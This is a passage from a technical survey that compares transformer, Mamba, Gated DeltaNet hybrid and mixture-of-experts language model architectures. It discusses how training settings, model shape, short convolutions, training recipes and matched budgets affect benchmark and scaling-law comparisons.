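The architectures rank differently on some tasks other than recall. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) tested in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters. Each prompt consisted of inputs and outputs $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots$ from a randomly drawn function $f$, and the model had to predict the next output. They trained separate transformers and Mamba models, of roughly equal size, on each kind of function.

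Transformers and Mamba performed about equally on linear regression, but transformers were better at learning decision trees. Mamba was better at ignoring meaningless examples when 90 per cent of the examples were copies of one meaningless pair, while the transformer was better when the meaningless examples varied. The largest differences appeared on two tasks where one of the architectures failed outright.

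One task was a version of associative recall with random vectors as keys and values. With 32 key-value pairs and 16 queries, Mamba's mean squared error was 0.15 and the transformer's was 0.00000025. The other task was sparse parity. Every input is a list of ten numbers, each 1 or −1, and the output is the product of two of them. The model has to work out from the examples which of the 45 possible pairs is being multiplied. A Mamba model with two layers learned this, but no transformer did better than guessing, even with 24 layers and a million training steps.

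This result is compatible with the theorem that Mamba cannot compute parity, despite the tasks' similar names. The theorem concerns counting ones in a string of any length, whereas sparse parity has ten positions and the difficulty is finding the two that matter.

A hybrid that starts with a Mamba layer and then alternates attention with Mamba solved both tasks. Park and colleagues also tried two benchmarks of in-context learning on artificial languages, GINC and RegBench. On GINC, the LSTM, an old recurrent design, scored 96 per cent, Mamba 87 and the transformer 84, with wide error margins on the last two. On RegBench, after the longer of two training runs, the transformer scored 99 per cent, Mamba 88 and the LSTM 74. Both benchmarks are meant to measure the same ability, but researchers who used only one would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which they chose.

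Work published in the same month supports the more general finding that a model can learn in context without attention. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) found that Mamba closely matched transformers on simple functions and on language tasks. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) later proved, for one simplified family of functions, that Mamba needs about as many examples in the prompt as a transformer. The paper attributes this to gating, the part of the layer that multiplies signals by input-dependent factors.

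### Gaps created by the training

Every result so far depends on how well the researchers trained each model. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, matters far more for some architectures than for others. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, trained more than 3,000 models to study this. Transformers solved associative recall over a wide range of learning rates, but Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly within a narrow range.

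*Zoology* had tried four learning rates for each architecture, between 0.0001 and 0.01. If they were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, neighbouring rates differed by a factor of 4.6. If an architecture trains well only within a window whose upper end is 1.5 times its lower end, a grid that coarse would miss the window about three times out of four. Giving both architectures the same four rates is unfair because it gives one of them a much better chance of success. With a finer grid, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its vectors, which it had failed to do with the original rates. Hyena improved too, but it still trailed attention when its vectors were short.

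A model's shape can also make a comparison misleading. Okpekpe and Orvieto repeated the copying test from *Repeat After Me*. A transformer with 150 million parameters copied perfectly, while a Mamba model with the same number of layers and the same width, but only 80 million parameters, scored zero. They can be matched at 150 million parameters by making Mamba either deeper or wider. With 24 layers instead of 12, Mamba scored 16 per cent, and with vectors of 1,408 numbers instead of 1,024, it scored 100 per cent. The two matched comparisons therefore support opposite conclusions. Width helps a recurrent model because it enlarges the state.

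Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude from such results that transformers and recurrent models differ mainly in how easily they train, and less in what they can express. This is well supported for short inputs but too strong as a general claim. Their hardest recall task has 64 pairs in 512 tokens, which is fewer than 1,700 bits and barely tests the limits of a fixed-size memory. The results do cast doubt on earlier experiments that found a recurrent model unable to recall after trying only a few learning rates. Working only within a narrow range of learning rates is still a real disadvantage for anyone who has to train the model. That disadvantage may belong to particular designs rather than to recurrent models in general, since DeltaNet trained about as reliably as a transformer in the same tests. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that the decay factor in Mamba weakens the training signal from distant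 tokens.

A larger distortion affected Long Range Arena, a set of tasks that researchers used for several years to argue for state-space models. *Long Range Arena* (2020) compared ten efficient variants of the transformer on long inputs. In one task, the model evaluates nested expressions such as `[MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0 [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9 2]]`, where the answer is 5. In others, it classifies the sentiment of film reviews that it reads one character at a time, or decides from a row of up to 16,384 pixels whether a path connects two points in an image. Researchers trained each model from scratch using only the task's labels. The transformer averaged 53.66 per cent over six tasks, and the state-space model S4 later averaged 86.09 per cent.

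In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) changed one step by training each model to predict hidden or upcoming tokens in the task's inputs, with no outside data, before training it on the labels. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Labels only | Token prediction first, then labels |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original configuration | 53.66 | 81.34 |
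| Transformer, enlarged, newer position encoding | 74.28 | 86.21 |
| S4 | 86.09 | 86.75 |

The original gap was 32 points. Improving the transformer removes nearly 21 points without any pretraining, and pretraining both models removes another 11, leaving half a point. On the film reviews, Amos and colleagues kept the total number of passes through the data at 30 and used a fifth of them for token prediction. The transformer's accuracy still rose from 79 to 90 per cent, so extra computation does not explain the gain from pretraining.

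Unlike attention, S4 has a built-in preference for retaining distant information. A transformer trained only on labels must learn which distances matter from a single label for every few thousand characters, whereas token prediction gives it feedback at hundreds of positions in the same text. That would explain why pretraining helps the transformer so much more. Consistent with this, a simplified recurrent model without most of S4's special design trailed S4 by more than five points when both learned from labels alone, but by only about one after pretraining. The comparison from scratch does measure how well models perform without pretraining, but every large language model is pretrained, so the comparison is weak evidence about them.

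Some gaps remained. On raw recordings of spoken commands, 16,000 samples long, the pretrained S4 scored 95 per cent and the pretrained transformer 86 per cent when both processed the sound strictly from left to right. On the longest path-tracing task, with 65,536 pixels, the transformer needed too much compute to run. *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) still compares its proposed architecture with the plain transformer's uncorrected scores from 2020.

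### Architectures are bundles of parts

Good training settings would not make these comparisons clean, because a name such as "Mamba" covers several components. Besides its state-space layer, Mamba has gates and a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. A standard transformer has no such convolution, but nothing prevents a designer from adding one. Okpekpe and Orvieto did this with one-layer models, removed the convolution from Mamba, and tested all four on associative recall:

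| | Without short convolution | With short convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2% | 99% |
| Mamba | 98% | 99% |

The top left and bottom right cells show the two architectures in their usual forms. Comparing only those cells suggests that attention is very poor at recall and Mamba very good, the reverse of what *Zoology* found when it compared two-layer attention with attention-free models. When both models have the convolution, they perform equally. The convolution's benefit also depends on the architecture, since it adds 97 points to attention and one point to Mamba.

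The recall example shows why attention gains so much from a convolution. In a one-layer model, the query A matches the key of the earlier A, but the model needs the 4 that came after it. If a convolution mixes each key with the previous token's, the key at the position of the 4 also contains A, and the query can find it directly. The convolution thus replaces the missing first layer. Accuracy reached 99 per cent when the convolution was added to the keys alone, but stayed at 2 per cent when it was added to the queries alone.

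Mamba's initial convolution may also explain the result on sparse parity. Park and colleagues found that a version of Mamba with the older, input-independent state-space layer solved the task just as well, so Mamba's selective update cannot be the reason. A transformer with a single Mamba block at the bottom also learned the task. They suggest that the convolution may be crucial, but they did not test it separately.

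Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, made the most systematic attempt to separate this part from the rest. He added the same kind of layer, which he calls a Canon layer, to every architecture:

$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{j=0}^{3}w_j\odot h_{t-j}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector of token $t$, the $w_j$ are learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each token receives a weighted sum of its own vector and those of the three tokens before it. These layers can go before or inside the attention or recurrent layer, and before or inside the feed-forward layer.

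He tested small models on five artificial tasks and left out recall and copying because he considered them too shallow. In the task for reasoning depth, the prompt lists links between items in random order, and the model has to follow several of them without writing out intermediate steps. For example, given B→D, D→A, A→C and C→B, the third item after B is C. The other tasks test branching dependencies, storing facts in parameters, arithmetic with memorised tables, and grammatical structure.

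Without Canon layers, the simplest recurrent design, gated linear attention (GLA), did worst. Mamba-2 was good at storing facts but weak at reasoning, and Gated DeltaNet and transformers reasoned best. With Canon layers, GLA could follow four links instead of one, and it overtook Mamba-2. Mamba-2 fell to the level of plain GLA when Allen-Zhu removed its own short convolution, so most of its advantage had come from the convolution, not its state-space update. Gated DeltaNet gained least from Canon layers, perhaps because its update rule already does some of the same mixing. Transformers could follow chains two to four times as long as before.

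This result contrasts with the table above, where Mamba hardly needed its convolution, but the models and tasks differ. A state-space layer can apparently manage a single lookup without a convolution, while a chain of lookups may require the mixing that a convolution provides at each step. Whether the short convolution confounds a comparison therefore depends on the skill being tested as well as the architecture.

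Some differences remained once all the models had Canon layers. Recurrent models stored about 40 per cent more knowledge, and transformers still reasoned two to four times deeper. Allen-Zhu attributes the second difference to errors that build up with each retrieval rather than to limited memory, since the recurrent states had far more capacity than the tasks required. If a model gets each lookup right 95 per cent of the time, it will complete a chain of four correctly about 81 per cent of the time and a chain of eight about 66 per cent of the time. These results are better evidence for a difference between attention and recurrence than a comparison of the usual architectures would be, because the models no longer differ in short-range mixing.

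### From small models to large ones

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) tested whether predictions from the small models held for larger ones, using 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. As predicted, Gated DeltaNet outperformed GLA at every size without Canon layers, but adding these layers nearly eliminated the difference. In this case, the artificial tasks were cheaper and more informative than ordinary benchmarks at the scale university researchers can usually afford, 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. At that scale, the benchmarks had shown few differences between well-tuned architectures, and changing the random seed alone could shift a score by 2 to 4 points.

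The same researcher designed the tasks and the layers and then ran the large test, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The finding that Gated DeltaNet's extra machinery adds little also depends on his choice of tasks. None of the five is a long series of swaps, where theory predicts the machinery would help if it allows negative eigenvalues.

Other artificial tasks have predicted the behaviour of large models poorly. Gated convolutions scored perfectly on single-query recall but did not perform as well on real text. Attention models with one layer fail at recall, but adding a second layer removes the failure, and Okpekpe and Orvieto advise against drawing conclusions from one-layer models. A small model trained only on key–value pairs can also devote all its capacity to them. It may reach the answer by a shortcut that a large model, which learns retrieval alongside many other skills,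 never develops. Researchers disagree about whether models of different sizes use the same mechanism.

Success on an artificial task shows that an architecture can learn a skill, but not that a model trained on ordinary text has learned it. Well-tuned Mamba models with two layers recalled 64 pairs from 512 tokens after training on that task. When Allen-Zhu asked his large models for a birth year stated somewhere in about 500 tokens of other text, every recurrent model did worse than the transformers of its size. Some of these recurrent models had matched or beaten the transformers on the standard benchmarks.

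## Large models trained alike except for architecture

The most direct way to find out how architecture affects a large language model is to train two models on the same text with the same procedure, changing only the architecture. Such matched runs are expensive, so researchers usually train each design only once. NVIDIA made one such comparison in 2024 and the Allen Institute for AI another in 2026, both with models of seven to nine billion parameters. In each, a hybrid beat a transformer overall, but the size of its lead depended on the measure, the length of training and details of the recipe.

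### NVIDIA's comparison of four architectures

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained a transformer, a Mamba model, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, each with 8.2 to 8.7 billion parameters. The hybrid has 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. They used one dataset of 1.1 trillion tokens and another of 3.5 trillion. Models trained on the same dataset had the same tokenizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule. They trained Mamba only on the smaller dataset because it ran almost three times slower than Mamba-2.

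The models still differed in more than attention and recurrence. The transformer had a different activation function and normalisation from the hybrid, and only the transformer encoded each token's position explicitly. Waleffe and colleagues had also tuned the hybrid's share of attention layers by training models of 130 million parameters, which had the lowest loss when about 8 per cent of layers were attention, whereas the transformer followed the established GPT-3 layout.

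After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, the transformer averaged 53.17 per cent on 12 standard tasks, Mamba-2 54.69 and the hybrid 55.82. The hybrid beat the transformer on every task, by 2.65 points on average. That average counts the MMLU exam twice, once with solved examples in the prompt and once without. Counting it once reduces the lead to about 2.5 points. Pure Mamba-2 beat the hybrid on half the tasks but did worse on MMLU and reading comprehension.

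The leads range from 0.2 points on the reading test RACE to 5.8 on MMLU without examples. Changing only the random seed shifted scores by up to 4 points in Allen-Zhu's smaller models, and most of the leads are no larger than that. Larger models trained for longer may vary less, but Waleffe and colleagues did not repeat their runs. All twelve wins out of twelve also come from the same two models, so they are weaker evidence than twelve independent wins would be.

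The ranking on MMLU changed with the length of training. The hybrid trailed the transformer for the first 1.5 trillion tokens and then overtook it. The gap between Mamba-2 and the transformer also narrowed. With five solved examples in the prompt, Mamba-2 scored 29 per cent and the transformer 46 after 1.1 trillion tokens, although the pure recurrent models kept up with the transformer when the test did not use answer letters. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the scores were 48.7 and 50.1. The longer run also used a larger batch and a higher learning rate, so the extra text may not account for the whole improvement.

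Results on long inputs were mixed. Waleffe and colleagues trained the transformer and the hybrid on another 50 billion tokens so they could handle inputs of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. On nine tasks with natural text, the transformer led by 0.6 points at the shorter length and 1.4 at the longer. On RULER, a set of 13 mostly artificial tasks that require finding and combining information in long text, the hybrid led by 12 and 13 points.

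Both sets include questions from HotpotQA. At 16,000 tokens, the transformer led on these questions by 48.6 to 42.2 in the first set, while the hybrid led by 44.0 to 37.3 in RULER. The two versions use different scoring rules and surround the relevant paragraphs with different irrelevant text. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that the irrelevant text confused the hybrid in one version but not the other. They also suspect their training recipe, which joined unrelated documents to make long sequences. This is common for transformers, but it might train a recurrent layer to treat separate documents as connected. They tested neither explanation.

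Nearly half of the hybrid's lead on RULER came from a single task, following a chain of variable assignments. At 16,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 83 per cent and the transformer scored 7 per cent. The prompt includes a solved example, and the transformer tended to copy the answer from it. The original transformer had scored 79 per cent on the same task at 4,000 tokens, so the gap may largely reflect how the transformer handles the example in a long prompt rather than an inability to follow variables.

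### Olmo Hybrid and the choice of yardstick

Olmo 3 is an open transformer with seven billion parameters. One in four of its layers attends to the whole text, and the rest use sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent few thousand tokens. To make Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and trained the model on about six trillion tokens. The comparison is therefore between local attention and recurrence, in models that both keep some full attention.

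Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 are not perfectly matched. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion. The hybrid also had a different learning-rate schedule and an improved mix of training text, which the institute had developed for a larger version of Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends early in training in a preliminary run with the older mix. This is reassuring, but the preliminary run cannot show how much the better text contributed over six trillion tokens.

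Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens and its MMLU accuracy with 49 per cent fewer. Both figures come from the same pair of training runs, but they differ because a token saving is the horizontal distance between two learning curves. Where a curve is nearly flat, even a small lead in score corresponds to a large saving in tokens.

There was no saving on some measures. The table gives average scores in per cent after pretraining and after mid-training, a shorter stage of training on selected text with more mathematics, code and questions.

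| Benchmarks | Olmo 3, pretraining | Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

After pretraining, the hybrid was behind on code and general questions, but after mid-training it led on all five groups. Its early deficit on code is awkward for the theory, since Merrill and colleagues use tracking variables in code as their main example of what a hybrid can do and a transformer cannot. On programming problems that the institute had not used in developing Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 2.9 per cent after pretraining and Olmo 3 scored 6.3 per cent. After mid-training, the hybrid scored 17.7 per cent and Olmo 3 scored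 17.8 per cent.

### What the scaling law supports

For a cleaner comparison, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to one billion parameters. All had the same text and optimiser settings. At five points in each run, the researchers reduced the learning rate to zero and measured the loss, which gave 35 measurements per architecture. They then fitted a scaling law to each set:

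$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and a finite amount of text, so a lower $B$ means a model needs less text to reach a given loss.

When they fitted all five values freely, the uncertainty was too large to tell the architectures apart, so they set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and fitted only $E$, $A$ and $B$. The data coefficient $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid (95 per cent interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). Neither $E$ nor $A$ differed clearly between the architectures.

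A difference of 12 per cent in $B$ implies a much larger difference in tokens. If $E$ and $A$ are equal, the transformer needs more text by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22}\approx 1.8$$

The small exponent also magnifies the uncertainty in the factor, which is 1.1 with the two nearest ends of the intervals and 3.0 with the two furthest. The evidence that the hybrid learns from less text is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much less. Even the finding that it learns from less text depends on giving both architectures the same exponents. The 35 measurements come from only seven training runs, so intervals that treat them as independent would be too narrow.

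For a training budget of 10²² floating-point operations, the fitted laws predict a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer. The 95 per cent interval for the hybrid's loss minus the transformer's runs from −0.14 to +0.06, which does not rule out equal losses or a small advantage for the transformer.

Merrill and colleagues also checked the scaling laws' predictions against the measured loss of trained models. The predictions were within 0.3 per cent for both seven-billion-parameter models, but were off by 1.7 per cent, or about 0.03, for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. That error is as large as the difference in loss between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 at the end of pretraining (2.14 against 2.17). The projection that a 70-billion-parameter transformer would need 1.9 times as many tokens as a hybrid is therefore much less certain than the saving measured at seven billion parameters.

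### Where the hybrid predicts better

An average loss gives equal weight to every token, although different tokens call on different skills. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compared the finished Olmo models one prediction at a time. Both models received the same preceding text, and for each token $x_i$ Li and Merrill calculated

$$\Delta_i=\log p_{\text{hybrid}}(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\log p_{\text{transformer}}(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

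A positive value means the hybrid gave the correct token a higher probability. These values were averaged by token type in prose, Python, HTML and LaTeX.

The hybrid led by 0.038 on content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and by 0.024 on function words, such as articles and prepositions. These leads correspond to probabilities about 3.9 and 2.4 per cent higher. The difference between content and function words remained after Li and Merrill controlled for how common and how difficult the tokens were. The hybrid's lead was also larger on opening brackets than on closing ones in all seven kinds of text they tested. On tokens that completed a sequence already seen in the document, the lead shrank towards zero as the repeated sequence grew longer.

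They also built short tests in which a model needs information from 32 to 1,024 tokens back. The hybrid was generally better at choosing a pronoun for a person introduced earlier, and at naming which of two people had a given attribute. On the second test, the transformer did worse than chance at some intermediate distances. The transformer was better at closing a bracket or tag, whatever the distance. Distance alone therefore does not determine which model does better.

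Li and Merrill attribute this pattern to the complementary strengths of recurrence and attention. They add that there is less room for improvement when few words could fill a position. If only $n$ words are possible, better information about the context can lower the loss by at most $\log n$. This is true, but even for two words the limit is 0.69, nearly 30 times the measured lead on function words, so it is too loose to explain why that lead is small.

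The better training text could also explain this pattern, because a model trained on better text might predict content words more accurately but gain little on copied passages. Li and Merrill describe the pair as closely matched in data mixture, although the two pretraining mixes differed. Their tests of three one-billion-parameter models are more convincing here, because those models were trained on the same mix.

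In those smaller models, the transformer and the pure Gated DeltaNet model had nearly the same average loss late in training, although the recurrent model was worse on repeated text and better than the transformer on other content words. On tokens that completed a repeated sequence of five, its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of either model with attention. A small lead on other tokens can easily offset such a gap. If copied tokens made up a fifth of a text and the recurrent model's loss were 0.15 higher on them, a lead of less than 0.04 on the remaining tokens would make the averages equal.

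Restricting the comparison to content words outside repeated sequences also doubled the largest gap between the transformer and the hybrid, from about 0.06 to 0.12. Some of this increase comes from how Li and Merrill chose the words, since they selected the ten word classes on which the seven-billion-parameter hybrid had its largest leads. The result for copied tokens doesn't have this problem, because the rule for choosing them did not depend on which model did better.

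### How the recipe enters a result

After mid-training, Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid to handle longer inputs. Attention layers in both Olmo models represent position by rotating the query and key vectors through angles that depend on where a token stands. Inputs longer than those in training produce unfamiliar angles. The method used for Olmo 3, YaRN, rescales some of the rotations to fit the longer input. A newer method, DroPE, removes the rotations and continues training without them. Merrill and colleagues tried both on the hybrid, with these results on RULER, in per cent:

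| Model and method | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

The paper's headline result is that the hybrid leads Olmo 3 by 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens. The lead is 6.0 points when both models use the same extension method, and switching the hybrid to DroPE adds the other 8.1. Merrill and colleagues do not report results for Olmo 3 with DroPE, so the table doesn't show whether a transformer would gain as much. They expect DroPE to suit hybrids because recurrent layers process tokens in order and so already carry some information about position. If they are right, part of the 8.1 points is due to the architecture.

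The 6.0-point lead also needs careful interpretation. Olmo 3 scores 70.9 at this length here but 67.8 elsewhere in the paper, so changing the evaluation set-up can apparently shift the score by three points. Most of Olmo 3's layers also have a limited attention window, so the result may not apply to a transformer with full attention in every layer. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 was still ahead.

The recipe also matters in post-training, which turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. Merrill and colleagues applied most of the Olmo 3 procedure to the hybrid. They trained it on long worked solutions, adding some examples of tool use, and then on direct answers. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Both models had the same data in the last two stages. The table shows scores before and after preference optimisation.

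| Benchmark | Olmo 3, before | Olmo 3, after | Hybrid, before | Hybrid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 67.1 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 51.0 | 69.3 | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 65.1 | 79.6 | 66.7 | 72.9 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 6.7 | 23.5 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| AlpacaEval, quality of chat replies | 21.8 | 43.3 | 25.6 | 56.3 |

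The models had equal AIME scores before this stage, but the same preference data then raised Olmo 3's score by 16.8 points and the hybrid's by only 3.4. The hybrid gained more on chat replies. The base hybrid had been slightly better at mathematics than the base transformer, but someone who tested only the finished models might conclude that hybrids are bad at it.

These results suggest, but do not prove, that a recipe developed on a transformer did not fully suit the hybrid. Merrill and colleagues expect that adapting the data would help, but have not yet tested this. A hybrid might also be worse at long chains of reasoning for some other reason. After the first stage, when both models wrote out their reasoning, the hybrid scored 3.4 points lower than the transformer on AIME 2024 and 5.6 points higher on MMLU.

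Software built for transformers can lower a hybrid's score too. In their first evaluations, Merrill and colleagues found that the hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless they switched off two optimisations in the program that generated the answers. One of these, compilation, slightly changes how the computer rounds numbers, and the resulting errors can accumulate in a recurrent layer's state. Storing the state at higher precision brought the scores back to a similar level with compilation switched on, which supports this explanation. An evaluator who used the default settings would have mistaken a numerical problem for a lack of ability.

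### Two findings about Mamba-2 hybrids

Before choosing Gated DeltaNet, Merrill and colleagues compared several designs under the same training settings. The table gives bits per byte averaged over mathematics, code and question answering, where lower is better. In both hybrids, a quarter of the layers that mix information between tokens use attention.

| Architecture | 370M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
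| Transformer | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Pure Mamba-2 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |

At one billion parameters, the Mamba-2 hybrid trails the transformer by 0.016, whereas NVIDIA's Mamba-2 hybrid beat its transformer on all 12 tasks. The studies differ in model size, training text, transformer design and measure, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. But they show that adding Mamba-2 layers to a transformer does not always improve it.

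Training length could help explain why the Mamba-2 hybrid fell behind the transformer at the largest size in the Olmo study, but not why it fell behind only there. Waleffe and colleagues trained on about 400 tokens per parameter, and their hybrid trailed on MMLU for the first 170 or so. The Olmo models in the table stopped at about 160, but the hybrid beat the transformer at all six smaller sizes with the same number of tokens per parameter. Waleffe and colleagues also used less attention, in one of every seven mixing layers, and neither study tested that proportion with the other's recipe.

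The Olmo result may also be partly noise. It rests on a single model size, where the transformer improved by 0.065 over the next smaller size, nearly twice its previous gain. Models of the same nominal size have different actual parameter counts, and Merrill and colleagues do not report repeated runs. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid's advantage is more convincing because the hybrid beat the transformer at every size.

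The reason Gated DeltaNet does better is less clear. Merrill and colleagues argue that language contains many small tasks, and that a model needs more examples to learn the ones its architecture cannot express exactly. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can express more of these tasks, so it should learn from less text. Yet at one billion parameters, a hybrid without negative eigenvalues averaged 0.667 on ordinary benchmarks, against 0.669 with them. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. On their artificial tasks, however, removing negative eigenvalues severely damaged the model's ability to track swaps, a form of state tracking.

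### Shared settings or separate tuning

Both studies gave the competing architectures largely the same training settings. This keeps researchers from tuning their preferred design more carefully than its rival, but it can still be unfair. Let $\eta_0$ be the shared settings, $L_a(\eta_0)$ the loss of architecture $a$ with them, and $L_a^*$ its loss with the best settings for that architecture. Then

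$$L_1(\eta_0)-L_2(\eta_0)=(L_1^*-L_2^*)+(r_1-r_2),\qquad r_a=L_a(\eta_0)-L_a^*$$

The quantity $r_a$ is the loss due to imperfect settings for architecture $a$. Comparing two architectures under shared settings is fair to each at its best only if $r_a$ is the same for both.

If the shared settings are ideal for the transformer, a hybrid that wins with them would win by at least as much after its own tuning, but a hybrid that loses might have lost only because of the settings. The Mamba-2 hybrid's result at one billion parameters is therefore hard to interpret, since Mamba can be very sensitive to the learning rate and the Olmo study reports no separate tuning for Mamba-2. Waleffe and colleagues first checked smaller models and found that similar settings suited Mamba and transformers. This supports their decision to share settings, although they do not report the results of the check.

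Shared settings may not favour the transformer. During pretraining, Olmo 3 had frequent and increasing spikes in the size of its gradients, which are used to update the model's parameters. Olmo Hybrid had fewer spikes, and their rate stayed steady. Merrill and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the hybrid tolerates high learning rates and noisy text better. It could equally mean that Olmo 3 would have gained more than the hybrid from different settings, in which case the shared settings exaggerated the hybrid's advantage.

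Tuning each design separately also has a problem, because a design that gets more attempts has more chances to do well. The two hybrids had already been through a search over the amount and placement of attention. The transformers had no equivalent search in these studies, but their designs came from years of earlier work. That advantage is hard to measure, and using the same learning rate for every model does not remove it.

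Shared settings are appropriate for testing whether a hybrid can replace a transformer in an existing training procedure without further work. Separate tuning is fairer for claims about the architectures themselves, provided that each design gets the same search budget and the researchers publish the results across settings. Hardly anyone can afford several full runs at six trillion tokens, so the search has to use small models. Its result then depends on whether each architecture's best settings change predictably as it grows.

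## Mixture-of-experts against dense models: which budget to hold equal

Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model multiplies the parameters it stores but barely changes the computation it does on each token. An MoE model with as many active parameters as a dense model therefore has far more parameters in total, while one with the same total does far less computation per token. An evaluator has to choose whether to match total parameters or computation per token, and the right choice depends on who will use the result.

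The table lists the main options. The last column gives the matching dense model for an MoE with 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, the size of Kimi Linear, an open hybrid model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Resource to equalise | Question this helps to answer | Dense partner |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Which design makes better use of a machine's memory? | 48B |
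| Active parameters | What do extra experts add at nearly the same computation per token? | 3B |
| Training tokens | Which design learns more from a limited supply of text? | Any size, trained on the same text |
| Training compute | Which design gives the better model for a fixed training budget? | 3B on the same text, or a larger model on less |
| Inference memory | Which model fits on a device together with a long prompt? | Near 48B, depending on the attention layers |
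| Speed | Which model answers better within a time limit? | Whichever model takes the same time |

Parameter count alone does not determine a model's memory use or speed. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 48B model, whether mixture-of-experts or dense, take up 96 GB, and those of the 3B dense model take up 6 GB. The attention layers' keys and values need additional memory, so with a long prompt, one of two equally large models may fit on a device when the other does not.

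Speed depends on how many tokens the hardware processes together. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) points out that moving parameters within the GPU's memory can limit an MoE's speed more than arithmetic does. Nemotron 3 Nano uses 6 of the 128 routed experts in a layer for each token. If tokens were routed evenly and independently, one token would need 5 per cent of the layer's routed experts, a batch of 16 tokens 54 per cent and a batch of 64 tokens 95 per cent. An MoE that reads few of its parameters at each step for one user may therefore read nearly all of them for many users, although it still does less arithmetic per token.

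### One MoE and five dense partners

Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about three times as much, because the model must also compute how to change its parameters. With $N_a$ active parameters and $D$ training tokens, the total is roughly

$$C\approx 6\,N_a\,D$$

For an MoE of Kimi Linear's size trained on 6 trillion tokens, this gives $6\times3\times10^9\times6\times10^{12}$, or about $1.1\times10^{23}$ operations. The table compares this MoE with five candidate dense models.

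| Dense partner | Training tokens | Operations | Same as the MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6T | 1.1 × 10²³ | Active parameters, tokens, compute |
| 7B | 6T | 2.5 × 10²³ | Tokens |
| 7B | 2.6T | 1.1 × 10²³ | Compute |
| 48B | 6T | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Total parameters, tokens |
| 48B | 0.375T | 1.1 × 10²³ | Total parameters, compute |

On the same text, the 7B model takes 2.3 times as much compute to train as the MoE, and the 48B model takes 16 times as much. A DeepSeek result, recounted by Li and colleagues, suggests how the choice of dense model could change the outcome. DeepSeekMoE, with 16 billion total and 2.5 billion active parameters, performed about as well as a 7B dense model trained on the same amount of text. It would presumably have beaten a 2.5B dense model and lost to a 16B one.

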